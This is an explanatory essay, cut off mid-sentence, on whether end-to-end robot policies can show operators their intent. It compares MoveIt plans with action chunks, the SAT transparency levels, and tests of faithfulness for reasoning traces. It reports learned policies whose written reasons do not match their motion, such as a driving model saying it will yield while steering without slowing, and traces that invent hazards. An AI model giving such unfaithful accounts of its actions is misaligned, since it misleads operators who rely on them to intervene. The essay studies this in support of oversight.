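# Whether end-to-end learned robot policies can show operators what they intend to do

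## From a stored plan to a policy that maps images to motion

An end-to-end policy is a single learned model that turns a robot's sensor readings, often together with an instruction in words, into motion commands. These policies now move robot arms and drive cars. They are an alternative to an older design, the modular stack, in which separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control pass explicit data to one another.

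An operator with a stop button wants to know what the robot will do next early enough to press it. A modular stack stores a plan that a screen can display. An end-to-end policy may not store one, so engineers have proposed showing the commands it has just computed, a predicted path, a generated video of the future, or a written explanation instead. How far an operator can rely on any of these depends on how the policy produces its motion. This section illustrates that with a robot arm at a table that somebody asks to put a cup on a shelf, and follows the job through both designs.

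### The cup in a modular stack

Developers often build the modular version with MoveIt, open-source planning software for robot arms. It runs on ROS, the Robot Operating System, which lets robot programs exchange messages. MoveIt takes depth images or point clouds (sets of measured points in space) from a camera and turns them into an occupancy map, a three-dimensional grid that marks which cells contain something. It combines this map with the arm's measured joint positions and any known object shapes to form a planning scene, its model of the robot and the surroundings. Once the gripper holds the cup, the planning scene can list the cup as rigidly attached to the arm, so the planner keeps both the cup and the fingers clear of the shelf's edge.

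The next step is a motion plan request, which contains the goal, usually a position and orientation for the gripper. The tutorial in MoveIt's *Motion Planning Pipeline* places the gripper 30 centimetres forward of the arm's base and 75 centimetres up. The request can also contain constraints, and an engineer would add one to keep a full cup upright. A person or another program has to translate "put the cup on the shelf" into these numbers.

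The planner then searches for a path, a sequence of arm positions free of collisions. A further step adds times to the path, within the speed and acceleration limits of each joint, to produce a trajectory, which is a list of joint angles with a time for each. MoveIt sends the trajectory to a controller. ROS's *joint_trajectory_controller* page describes one that fills in the motion between the listed points and tries to reach each point at its listed time. If the arm strays from the trajectory by more than a set tolerance, the controller aborts and holds the arm where it is.

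Drawing this plan takes a few lines of code. The tutorial program copies the trajectory from the planner's response into a display message and publishes it to RViz, the ROS viewer, which draws it as a line through space. When the application executes the motion, the controller receives the same list of joint angles, so the line depicts the coming motion. Software can also query the ROS controller for its state at a chosen future time.

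The line can still mislead. If the depth camera misses a glass vase, the planning scene has empty space where the vase stands, and the planner may run the path straight through it. The screen then shows exactly what the arm will do, but wrongly shows the path as clear.

Plans also go out of date. MoveIt's *Hybrid Planning* guide says that planning once and executing in a single run works in well-known, static surroundings but breaks down for jobs like serving someone a glass of water. The guide's solution is to run a slow global planner alongside a fast local one. In its example, two new obstacles appear after the global planner has finished. The local planner detects the coming collision, holds the arm still until a new trajectory arrives, and blends that into the old one. The controller also splices trajectories. According to ROS's *Trajectory Representation*, it follows the old trajectory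 until the new one's start time, discards any new waypoints whose time has already passed, and joins what is left. A screen that fails to refresh at such a moment shows a plan the robot has dropped. Engineers can fix this like any ordinary software bug, because the current plan is always stored in memory as a list of numbers whose meaning they know.

### The cup in a vision-language-action model

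A vision-language-action model, or VLA, does the same job with learned networks from end to end. Most VLAs start from a vision-language model, a large neural network trained on images and text that can answer questions about an image. Engineers then attach an action head, a smaller network that converts the large network's internal results into robot commands.

*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds an unusually large policy around a model with 552 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. In the cup example, camera images of the table and the words of the instruction would enter as tokens, the small units that the network processes. Each layer of the network computes a new list of numbers for every token, and these lists are the network's activations. ScaleVLA runs only the first 20 of the model's 40 layers, then passes the activations (5,120 numbers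 per token) to the action head, which also receives the arm's joint readings. The remaining 20 layers, which would go on to produce text, never run, so the policy doesn't describe the cup and the shelf in words before moving the arm, though the full model probably could.

The team left out the words for speed. ScaleVLA takes a median of 216 milliseconds per decision in one simulated kitchen benchmark, running on four data-centre chips. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra can also control robots by reasoning about each move and reviewing the result, but Yu and colleagues point out that this makes every decision slow and costly.

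The action head outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, ScaleVLA predicts 16 steps, executes eight, takes new pictures and predicts again. The robot moves the cup to the shelf through a series of these chunks, each computed afresh. An early chunk may cover only the first moments of the reach, though the time a chunk covers varies between policies.

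*ActionCache* (2026) divides action heads into two main classes. Autoregressive heads generate motion one token at a time, as a language model generates text. Engineers split the range of each command, such as the gripper's sideways movement, into small intervals and assign a token to each. The network takes each token it picks as input before picking the next, so long chunks need many passes.

Heads of the other class, diffusion and flow-matching heads, begin with random numbers and refine the whole chunk at once. ScaleVLA uses flow matching, and the arithmetic is simple. During training, take a chunk $A$ from a human demonstration and a chunk of pure noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix them in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

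$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A$$

The mixture is all noise at $\tau = 0$ and the demonstrated motion at $\tau = 1$, and the straight line from the noise to the motion has the constant direction $A - \epsilon$. The action head takes the mixture, $\tau$, the activations and the joint readings as input and learns to predict that direction. On the robot, where there is no demonstration to mix in, the head starts from fresh noise, predicts a direction and moves the numbers a little way along it. After four such steps, ScaleVLA has a chunk that the arm can execute.

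Diffusion and flow-matching heads start from noise because people do the same task in different ways. Some demonstrators carry the cup to the left of a vase and some to the right. A head trained to output one best guess with the smallest average error may settle in the middle, where the vase is. *SmoLSTM* (2026) uses sampling because several action sequences can suit one situation, and their average may be invalid. The size of the problem depends on the task. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) compared four heads on otherwise identical policies. A head that predicts the chunk directly in one pass succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for a diffusion head with 16 passes and 54.7% for a flow-matching head with ten. A flow-type head that needs only one pass did best, at 55.6%.

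The refinement passes seem to be numerical clean-up, so an operator has little reason to expect a half-finished chunk to reveal any weighing of options. Given the same view of the table but different starting noise, the same policy may go round the other side of the vase. No variable in the program stores "left" or "right" until the sampling finishes.

### What has disappeared

The table sets the two designs side by side while the arm carries the cup.

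| | Modular stack | VLA with no extra outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Where things are | Occupancy map and planning scene, in metres | Activations, with no entry labelled cup, shelf or vase |
| The goal | A target pose for the gripper | The words of the instruction |
| The route | A collision-checked path to the shelf | Nothing beyond the current chunk |
| What the controller receives | Joint positions with times | Joint positions or other short-range commands, often without times |

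The bottom row changes least. The ROS controller's documentation now has a section on action chunks from learned policies, which it describes as short lists of positions with no velocities and often no timing. The controller can fit a smooth curve through the positions and assign the times itself. From there to the motors, execution is much the same for a learned policy as for a planner, and a screen can draw a chunk about as easily as a planned trajectory.

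Nothing above that row has a known meaning any more. The policy must detect the cup's position somehow, or it could not grasp the cup, but no line of code can request that position and get coordinates back. The policy stores no target on the shelf and no complete route. Without a map, a route could not be checked for collisions anyway, unless an engineer added a separate collision checker. Self-driving cars have the same difficulty. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) observe in *Drive the Thoughts* that the internals of a driving network are not expressed in the terms of driving rules, such as vehicles, lanes and right of way, so engineers struggle to check them against those rules.

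Engineers accept the loss of explicit data because people had to design every one of those interfaces by hand, and the planner could never use anything the occupancy map left out. End-to-end training removes the interfaces and adjusts the whole system together. There are other ways to bring learning into robots. *Weights or Skills?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts VLAs with systems in which a language model writes a program that calls ready-made perception and control routines. An operator who reads code can inspect such a program before it runs.

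### Policies with an extra output

Some end-to-end policies produce something a person can look at, in addition to their commands. A world-action model, or WAM, is a policy that learns to predict future video as well as actions. For the cup, it might generate frames in which the gripper closes, lifts the cup and sets it on the shelf. A plain world model predicts the result of a given action but does not choose actions. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes four designs, and a policy called a WAM may not produce any video to watch. Some WAMs generate the video first and derive the actions from it, and some generate both together. Others use only the internal features of a video model and never produce finished frames. In the fourth design, video prediction serves to train the policy, and engineers can remove that part of the network before the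 robot goes to work.

A reasoning VLA also writes text, called a reasoning trace, that describes the scene, the next subgoal or the reason for a move. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model, treats driving as one sequence of camera images, the car's recent motion, the reasoning, and then a trajectory of 64 points at ten per second. The model generates each part with access to everything before it, so the text can influence the trajectory, but we can't tell from the order alone whether it does. The traces are short and plain. Yu, Feng and Elbaum quote one from a later model in the same family: "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red."

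### What an operator needs from a display

A transparency display is a screen or overlay that tells a human operator what an automated system is doing, why, and what it will do next. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) worked out what such a display should contain, mainly for soldiers who work with partly independent robots. Their three-level SAT model builds on situation awareness, a research term for noticing what is going on around you, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

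Level 1 covers the robot's current state, its goal and the action it proposes, so the operator can tell what it is doing and what it is about to do. For the cup, a line drawn to the shelf would show this. One experimental interface for unmanned vehicles draws a proposed route as a dashed line and makes it solid once the operator confirms it.

Level 2 covers the reasoning behind an action and the constraints on it. If the arm swings wide, for example, the operator would learn from Level 2 information that a vase blocks the direct path.

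Level 3 covers the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty in both. At this level, the operator wants to know what will happen if they let the robot carry on. For example, the cup may arrive in four seconds, or it may well catch the shelf's edge.

Together, the three levels should help the operator decide whether to step in, but Chen and colleagues do not always require all three. When time is short, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough without the reasons. More information also takes longer to read, which can delay an operator who may need to stop the robot.

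A good display should lower an operator's trust in an unreliable robot, so the aim is not to make people trust the robot. Chen and colleagues want operators to accept the robot's choice when it is right and override it when it is wrong, and they count the opposite response in either case as a failure. A reassuring display that hides a bad plan makes operators more likely to accept a wrong choice.

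The modular stack does fairly well on these levels. The trajectory provides level 1, the planning scene and constraints provide much of level 2, and the timing provides a little of level 3, though an ordinary planner doesn't estimate the probability of success. A VLA with no extra outputs provides only its current action chunk, which is a small part of level 1. Imagined video looks like it could contribute to level 3, and a reasoning trace looks like it could contribute to level 2.

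Chen and colleagues had a different kind of machine in mind. One of their examples is a robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. A goal-reasoning program generates an explicit series of states, actions and events for the robot and passes events to the display module. In a robot like that, the reasons on the screen come from the program that picks the actions. A network that has learned to write plausible reasons or generate plausible video can fill every level of the display with content that has no effect on where the arm goes next.

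## What "intent" means, and when a display of it is true

Whether a screen shows a robot's intent depends on what "intent" means. In *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on robots that signal their intentions to people and found that the term lacks a clear definition. They extracted 172 signals and sorted them into four types: motion, attention, state and instruction. For example, a path drawn in augmented reality signals motion, and a coloured light strip can signal the robot's state.

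These types describe what the person receives. Sorting intent by what a signal must match helps in judging whether the signal is true.

### Four senses of intent

| Sense of "intent" | Example with the cup | What an end-to-end policy may hold |
|---|---|---|
| The motion about to happen | The gripper will move 10 centimetres left | The current action chunk, and nothing after it |
| The expected outcome | The cup will stand upright on the shelf | Nothing, unless training included predicting the future |
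| The goal | Get the cup onto the shelf | The words of the instruction |
| The reason | The vase blocks the direct route | Some dependence on the camera images, which may not fit into a sentence |

Chen and colleagues drew partly on a framework called Beliefs, Desires, Intentions when they designed their transparency levels. An agent in this framework stores its beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit data, so a programmer could look up every row of the table, but a learned policy is guaranteed to have only the top row.

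A policy can pick a good motion without computing where the motion leads. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves a related result for a kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to estimate each action's value, the total reward to expect after taking it, and picks the action with the highest value. In the paper's example, the program starts at a fork, and each branch ends in a choice between a move worth 1 point and a move worth 2, so both branches have a value of 2. The value is only a total of future rewards, so nobody can tell from it which branch the program will take.

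Yau and colleagues therefore keep a second record during training, of the states that the program expects to pass through, and update it together with the values. In simplified blackjack, the record for a badly trained player showed that it expected to go bust on the next card, which explained why it stopped drawing so early. Running the program in a simulator would show where it actually ends up, which differs from the record if training has left it with wrong expectations. The theorem doesn't cover VLAs, which mostly learn by copying demonstrations. But copying a motion doesn't require an estimate of the outcome either, so a VLA may not have one to show. A WAM has at least learned to predict future video.

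A policy's goal may differ from the instruction it is given. If every cup in the demonstrations went to the left-hand shelf, the policy may carry cups there whatever the operator types. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) holds that learned agents have no explicit goals in their models, so an observer can only infer a goal with some level of confidence. The paper infers a goal by estimating how much the agent could affect the probability of a given result, and how far its behaviour looks aimed at that result. This calculation needs a probabilistic model of the surroundings, which a VLA does not supply.

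Here, a reason for a motion is anything in the input that would have changed the motion had it been different. Every policy that responds to its cameras has such reasons, but they may be spread over thousands of pixels. Finding the vase in the policy's activations wouldn't show that the vase affected the motion. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a representation from which it was easy to read how decided an agent was, but editing that representation did not reliably change what the agent did.

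Viewers tend to infer goals and beliefs that a display doesn't show. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), people who explained short clips of self-driving cars often described the cars as having goals and beliefs. So an operator who sees a line bending round a vase will probably take it as evidence that the robot has detected the vase, though the line shows only a motion.

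### Grounding, consistency and causal faithfulness

A car's screen might display "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down". *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a sentence implies both that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a real cause of the slowing. An operator also relies on the car actually slowing down. Checking all this takes three tests. Below, $o$ stands for what the sensors deliver, $z$ for the displayed content and $a$ for the motion.

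Grounding is whether $z$ is true of the scene. The simple check is to look for the pedestrian. A harder one, which Manalu and colleagues use, is to erase the pedestrian from the camera images, giving $o^{-}$, and run the model again:

$$z^{-} \sim \pi(z \mid o^{-}), \qquad a^{-} \sim \pi(a \mid z^{-}, o^{-})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\sim$ means "sampled from". If the new text still mentions a pedestrian, the old text probably came from a habit of phrasing and depended little on the image.

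Consistency is whether $z$ agrees with what the robot then does. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, score it as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{align}}(o_{t:t+H},\, z)\right]$$

where $o_{t:t+H}$ are the observations over the next $H$ steps and $R_{\text{align}}$ measures whether they satisfy the subgoal in the text. If the text is "pick up the soup", the soup should end up in the gripper. A weaker version compares the text with the commanded motion alone, and an arm that reaches for the soup and knocks it over would pass that one. Wu and colleagues call their property "embodied CoT faithfulness" (CoT is short for chain of thought), which is confusing, because nothing in the formula concerns causes. A passenger who called out every turn correctly would score perfectly.

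Causal faithfulness is whether the motion depends on $z$. An intervention test replaces the text, holds the images fixed and measures how far the path moves. Manalu and colleagues write this as

$$d_T = \mathcal{D}(a_T, a_{\text{self}}), \qquad \Delta_T = d_T - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path that follows the model's own text, $a_T$ is the path after an edit $T$ to that text, such as changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and $\mathcal{D}$ is a distance between the two paths, such as the average gap between matching points. A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the meaning, so subtracting its effect removes the part of the response that any rewording would cause. In a hypothetical case where the reversed instruction shifts the path by 60 centimetres and a harmless rewording shifts it by 50, the change in meaning accounts for only 10 centimetres.

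However, $\Delta_T$ is only a distance, so a large value shows that the motion responded to the new meaning, but somebody still has to check that it responded the right way.

A model can pass one test and fail another. Manalu and colleagues found that the driving model AutoVLA usually turned the way its text indicated but responded little to the text's meaning, while Alpamayo 1.5 responded more but often turned the other way.

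Whether a display of intent is true has little to do with how convincing it is. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a language system that highlights words to explain each of its answers. When the answer is right, it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and perform better at their task, though none of the highlights accurately show how the system works.

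Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither people's ratings nor their performance can measure faithfulness. If the raters already knew how the model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation. Similarly, operators can like a robot's screen, and even work better with it, even if what it shows has nothing to do with how the robot moves. Researchers have not yet agreed on a replacement for human judgement. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available proxies for faithfulness rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

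### The trace as a link between camera and motion

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account for policies that write out their reasoning before they move. It first separates functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that selects the action. A trace can be functional without being faithful. For instance, learning to write about vases might improve a network's perception of vases even if the arm's motion never depends on the words.

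Foutter and colleagues split the trace into steps $z_1, \dots, z_K$. In their driving model there are three: a description of the scene, a justification for the move, and a pair of decisions from a fixed list, such as "yield" and "lane keeping". The policy then factors as

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid z, o)\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi(z_k \mid z_{<k}, o)$$

where $z_{<k}$ means all the steps before $z_k$. This only records the order of generation. The observation $o$ appears in every factor, including the one that produces the motion, so the network is free to compute the motion from the images and ignore the text. A faithful policy, in their account, has a stricter form:

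$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\,\prod_{k=2}^{K}p(z_k \mid z_{k-1})\;p(a \mid z_K)$$

Now each step depends only on the one before it, and the images affect the motion only by way of the text. To test for this, overwrite a step by hand with some other text $z'$, which the notation $do(z_k = z')$ expresses. The policy is mechanistically faithful if, for every step and every replacement,

$$p\big(a \mid o, z_{<k}, do(z_k = z')\big) = \sum_{z_{k+1},\dots,z_K} p(z_{k+1} \mid z')\cdots p(z_K \mid z_{K-1})\;p(a \mid z_K)$$

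The left side is the motion after the text is overwritten. The right side is the motion when the later steps follow from the new text and the motion follows from the last step, summed over every possible outcome of those later steps. The right side doesn't include the images, so if an engineer changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car must turn right whatever the cameras show.

Probably no useful policy could meet this definition in full. The words "lane keeping" don't specify how sharply the road bends, so a car that steered from those words alone couldn't follow the curves. Real driving models give their action heads both the text and the images. It seems better to treat the equation as one end of a scale, and Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued for measuring faithfulness by degree. In this reference, causal faithfulness requires only that changing the text changes the motion accordingly.

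Because overwriting steps is impractical during training, Foutter and colleagues fall back on checks that need only the finished trace. There are five, and each asks whether one item agrees with another:

- the scene description with the camera images, $(o, z_1)$
- the justification with the scene description, $(z_1, z_2)$
- the decision with the justification, $(z_2, z_3)$
- the path with the decision, $(z_3, a)$
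- the path with the justification, $(z_2, a)$

The last pair is there to catch a policy whose path fits its decision label but not its explanation. Writing $R(u,v) = 1$ when a pair agrees and 0 when it doesn't, and $\mathcal{C}$ for the set of five pairs, the score for a whole trace $\tau$ is

$$\mathcal{F}(\tau) = \prod_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}} R(u,v)$$

One failure makes the product zero.

They sketch a proof that a mechanistically faithful policy always scores 1, provided that the judge of each pair makes no mistakes. In a faithful policy, each step comes from the one before it, so neighbouring items agree. The justification and the path are not neighbours, but the justification affects the path only through the decision, so the path traces back to the justification as well. Every $R$ is therefore 1, and so is their product.

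The checks can show that a trace is unfaithful but can't confirm that it is faithful, because a policy can write a trace that passes all five while computing its motion straight from the images. Such a trace is a rationalisation. Foutter and colleagues still find the checks useful enough to train a critic on, after a human evaluation found only a loose link between good reasoning and good driving.

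Even the "necessary" half seems to need an extra assumption. From the fact that each step comes from the one before, the proof infers that the two agree, which doesn't follow. A network that swung right whenever its text was "left" would satisfy the overwriting equation but fail the fourth check. A network could also describe a vase when its images show an empty table, and every later step would follow faithfully from that mistake. The proposition holds if faithful generation already includes getting the meaning right at each step.

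### Two robots with the same caption

An invented example shows why the causal question matters to an operator. Two robots carry cups past a vase, and each has a screen with a caption. On the narrated robot, a separate model writes the caption from the same camera feed, and the arm's policy never receives it. On the self-captioned robot, the policy writes the caption and takes it as input before it computes the motion. For a thousand runs, the vase stands in its usual place, both captions are "Going left around the vase", and both arms go left, so both captions are perfectly consistent with the motion.

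Somebody replaces the ceramic vase with a clear glass one. The narrated robot's policy doesn't detect the glass vase and sends the arm straight at it. The narrator has better vision and detects the vase. It has learned to associate vases with detours, so it writes "Going left around the vase," and the operator doesn't press the stop button. The narrator's better vision makes things worse here, because the caption describes what a competent robot would do instead of what this one is doing.

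On the self-captioned robot, the same failure of vision would produce a caption like "Moving straight to the shelf", and an operator who can see the vase would know to stop the arm. This assumes that the caption controls the motion. In a VLA whose action head also receives the images, the caption may read "left" while the arm goes straight, and the thousand ordinary runs would not have shown whether the caption controlled the arm.

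Developers have built versions of both. In 2023 Wayve introduced LINGO-1, an "open-loop driving commentator" for its self-driving software, in *Robot car talk*. Its successor, LINGO-2, combines language and driving in a single model (Wood, 2024, *Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2*).

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) already distinguished rationalisations, which justify a driving network's output afterwards, from introspective explanations, which draw on its internal state. They trained one text generator to attend to the same parts of the image as the driving network, and another without that constraint for comparison. But both generators learned from sentences by people who had watched the driving videos and had no access to the driver's reasons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences are often rationalisations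 themselves.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) avoids that problem by taking its example sentences from a rule-based planner. The planner produces a path and a log of the constraints and safety checks behind it, and software turns the log into text, so the training text gives the planner's real reasons. But a network that learns to reproduce both the text and the path may still compute one without the other, so it needs the same intervention test as any other policy.

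### Does a display need to explain, or only to predict?

Someone who builds displays might find all this too demanding. An operator with a stop button could get by with an accurate forecast, and the argument for that view has three premises:

1. The operator's job is to decide in time whether to stop the robot.
2. For that, the operator has to know what the robot will do and what will come of it, and doesn't have to know why.
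3. A display that matched the motion on the runs engineers tested will also match it on the runs where the operator ought to step in.

It would follow that engineers can test a display for consistency and leave its causal role alone.

The first premise is roughly right for the seconds before a collision. Afterwards, someone has to decide whether to restart the robot, reword the instruction or call an engineer, and for that it matters whether the vase the arm stopped for was really there. Kim and colleagues thought that rationalisations could help people accept a self-driving car but would help them less to understand and anticipate it.

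The second premise has good support, including from Chen and colleagues, who accept that a hurried operator can do without the reasons. A drawn action chunk explains nothing, but it is an excellent forecast for as long as the chunk lasts, because the controller receives the same numbers. Researchers who study language models also score explanations by how well they help an observer predict the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives an observer a model's explanation, asks for a prediction of the model's behaviour on changed inputs, and measures the improvement over an observer who saw no explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs a similar comparison with human users and treats the result as a measure of usefulness.

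The first of these reported a benefit, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from specially trained models helped weak observers and hurt strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

Those experiments change the inputs, which is more than the third premise requires, and that premise is the weak one. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs and ten of them call for a takeover. A caption that matches the motion on the other 990 and fails on all ten scores 99% but is useless to the operator. Operators step in when the policy has got something wrong, so the ten runs are unlikely to resemble the rest, and a narrator that learned from successful runs will tend to fail on them. On ordinary runs, its caption and the motion agree because both depend on the same visible vase.

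There is some evidence from driving models. Foutter and colleagues took 66 driving scenes and used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote text that responded suitably to the hazard in about 17% of scenes (roughly eleven) and planned a suitable path in about 15%. It did both, with the path following from the text, in under 5% (about three scenes). In one scene, it wrote that the car would yield to a cyclist but planned a path that steered without slowing down.

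The counts are small, another AI model was the judge, and none of the models had trained on generated images. The scores also penalise a car whose text and path both ignore a hazard, which is bad driving but a consistent display. Even so, an operator would have relaxed in the scenes where the text did mention the hazard.

Robot arms show the same pattern. Wu and colleagues found that written plans often stayed correct while the motion failed to follow them, especially in situations unlike the training data. In their example, the plan is to pick up the soup, but the gripper closes on the cream cheese. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no correlation across driving models between how well they answered causal questions about a scene and how accurately they predicted a path. So a policy that describes unusual scenes well may still handle them badly.

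The third premise therefore fails for a display that merely accompanies the motion. Causal faithfulness gives a better reason to expect agreement in a strange scene, since the caption still influences the motion there. This doesn't guarantee agreement, because engineers usually measure faithfulness, like agreement, on ordinary scenes, and the text may have less influence when the images are unusual. Jacovi and Goldberg suggested measuring faithfulness separately for different regions of the input. For a robot with a stop button, the most important region is the set of situations in which someone should press it.

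### A caption can cause the motion and still be false

Even if engineers establish that the text steers the robot, the text can still be wrong about the world. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran Alpamayo 1.5 in a driving simulator whose images differ from the real footage it had trained on. On an empty suburban road, the car tended to get stuck while its reasoning traces described speed bumps and animals that were not there. It did not finish the route in any of its four attempts. When the researchers replaced the traces with text about accelerating, it finished every time.

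Although these traces were wrong about the road, they were quite informative about the car. An operator behind the wheel would have seen "speed bump" on the screen and an empty road through the windscreen, and could have worked out what had gone wrong. In this case, an ungrounded caption that drives the motion is more useful than a narrator's accurate description of an empty road, which would have left the stop unexplained. But the operator needs an independent view of the scene. A remote operator on a poor video link might reasonably conclude that there was an animal in the road, and wait.

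## Showing the motion itself: action chunks and predicted paths

The action chunk is the most direct thing a learned policy can show. But the arm may not follow the whole path drawn from a chunk, mostly because the robot tends to stop executing the chunk partway through and compute another.

### From commands to a line

Policies differ in what their commands mean, and the drawing program has to use the right convention. Some policies output small moves of the gripper relative to its present position. The program adds them up, so a gripper that starts at $p_0$ and receives the moves $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ should reach, after $k$ of them,

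$$p_k = p_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\delta_i$$

Other policies output joint angles, and the program works out where those angles put the gripper. Engineers call this forward kinematics. For a flat arm with two links of lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$ and joint angles $q_1$ and $q_2$, the gripper is at

$$x = l_1\cos q_1 + l_2\cos(q_1+q_2), \qquad y = l_1\sin q_1 + l_2\sin(q_1+q_2)$$

A real arm has more joints and moves in three dimensions, but the program still works outwards from the base, one link at a time. *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses both conventions for one open VLA, with joint angles for physical arms and relative gripper moves for the simulated LIBERO tasks.

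A program can draw the wrong path if it misinterprets the commands in an action chunk. In *GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026), a WAM for many kinds of robot, most joint commands are offsets from the joint's position at the start of the chunk. If 16 such offsets rise steadily from 1 degree to 16 degrees, the joint ends up 16 degrees from where it began, but a program that summed the offsets would draw it turning 136 degrees.

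Cars have a convention of their own. *Alpamayo-R1* represents the car's future motion as an acceleration $a_i$ and a curvature $\kappa_i$ (how tightly the path bends) for each tenth of a second. To draw the path, a program steps forward through time, updating the speed $v$ and the heading $\theta$:

$$v_{i+1} = v_i + a_i\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \kappa_i v_i\,\Delta t$$

At each step it also moves the car a distance $v_i\,\Delta t$ along its heading.

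To draw the line on a camera image, the program also needs the camera's exact position and the way its lens maps the world onto pixels. An engineer can measure these once for a camera bolted to the ceiling. But humanoids have cameras in their moving heads and wrists, and Sidorov and colleagues point out that projecting gripper positions into those views requires exact calibration of every camera. A small error could make a line that leads to the cup appear to lead to the vase next to it.

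### How far ahead the line reaches

A chunk of $H$ commands at $f$ commands per second covers the next $H/f$ seconds. The figures below for $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, come from *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025). OpenVLA, an older model, outputs one action at a time, so it has no chunk to draw (Huang, Li and colleagues, *ActProbe*, 2026).

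| Policy | Commands per call | Commands per second | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1 | varies with the robot | one step |
| MolmoAct2 on a two-armed robot | 30 | 30 | 1 second |
| MolmoAct2 on LIBERO | 10 | 10 | 1 second |
| GreenWAM on RoboTwin (simulated two-armed tasks) | 16 | about 16.7 | about 1 second |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 50 | 50 | 1 second |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 64 | 10 | 6.4 seconds |

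The robot-arm policies all predict about one second of motion. MolmoAct2 makes this a rule by setting the chunk length equal to the control rate. A gripper moving at 25 centimetres per second covers only 25 centimetres in that time, so when the arm starts reaching for a cup, the line showing its predicted path may well end in mid-air. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 89 metres in 6.4 seconds. Whether one second is enough warning for an operator with a stop button depends on how long people need to take over.

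### How much of the line the robot follows

The look-ahead is an upper limit, because robots often replan before a chunk runs out. $\pi_{0.5}$ is usually set to run 25 of its 50 actions before computing a new chunk, so the robot never executes the second half of the line as drawn. Sidorov and colleagues run all 16 actions on RoboTwin, but only 10 of 20 on CALVIN, another set of simulated tasks. The line could look the same to an operator in both cases, even though the robot would follow all of it on RoboTwin and replan the second half on CALVIN.

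An engineer could remove this problem by making the robot run every chunk to the end, so that it always follows the line the operator sees, but the robot may then do its job worse. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports experiments that vary how many actions the robot runs before replanning. With $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO, the choice made little difference, as fixed settings from two to ten actions gave average success rates between 93.0% and 94.9%. It made a large difference in a physical pen-tidying task, where the robot succeeded 40% of the time when running 20 actions at a time and 10% of the time when running 50.

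*Knowing When to Stop* proposes a method that uses attention patterns inside the network to choose the number of actions for each chunk. It reached 97.25% on LIBERO. Because the number of actions varies, the reliable part of a displayed path changes length from one chunk to the next. The software could mark where the robot will replan if the policy sends that number to the screen.

### A chunk is one random draw

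Because most action heads start from random noise, a displayed chunk is just one of the chunks the policy might have produced. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reports that the alternatives can differ widely even in a run that succeeds. They usually form separate groups, such as chunks that pass left of a vase and chunks that pass right of it, with few in between.

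The same work samples a batch of chunks at every step and measures how widely they spread. A display could draw every chunk in the batch as a line. If half the lines went left of the vase and half went right, the operator would see that the robot could still go either way, which a single line can't show.

Sampling several action chunks takes computing time that a robot may not have. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compared its failure detector with three others that needed 32 samples each, which made them too slow to run live, so the team had to test them on recordings. Some policies already sample several chunks and choose one, for example by matching each against a written plan. For these policies, the screen should show nothing until the choice is made.

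An engineer can also fix the noise by starting every call from the same stored random numbers. Seligmann and colleagues mention this as an option when a task doesn't need varied behaviour. The same images then always produce the same chunk, which makes a surprising motion easier to reproduce. But the images change as soon as the arm moves, and the next chunk may still take the arm round the other side.

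### Measuring how much successive chunks disagree

When a robot replans early, the unused end of the old chunk covers the same moments as the beginning of the new one. The gap between them shows how far the line moved at the redraw. Seligmann and colleagues compute it as

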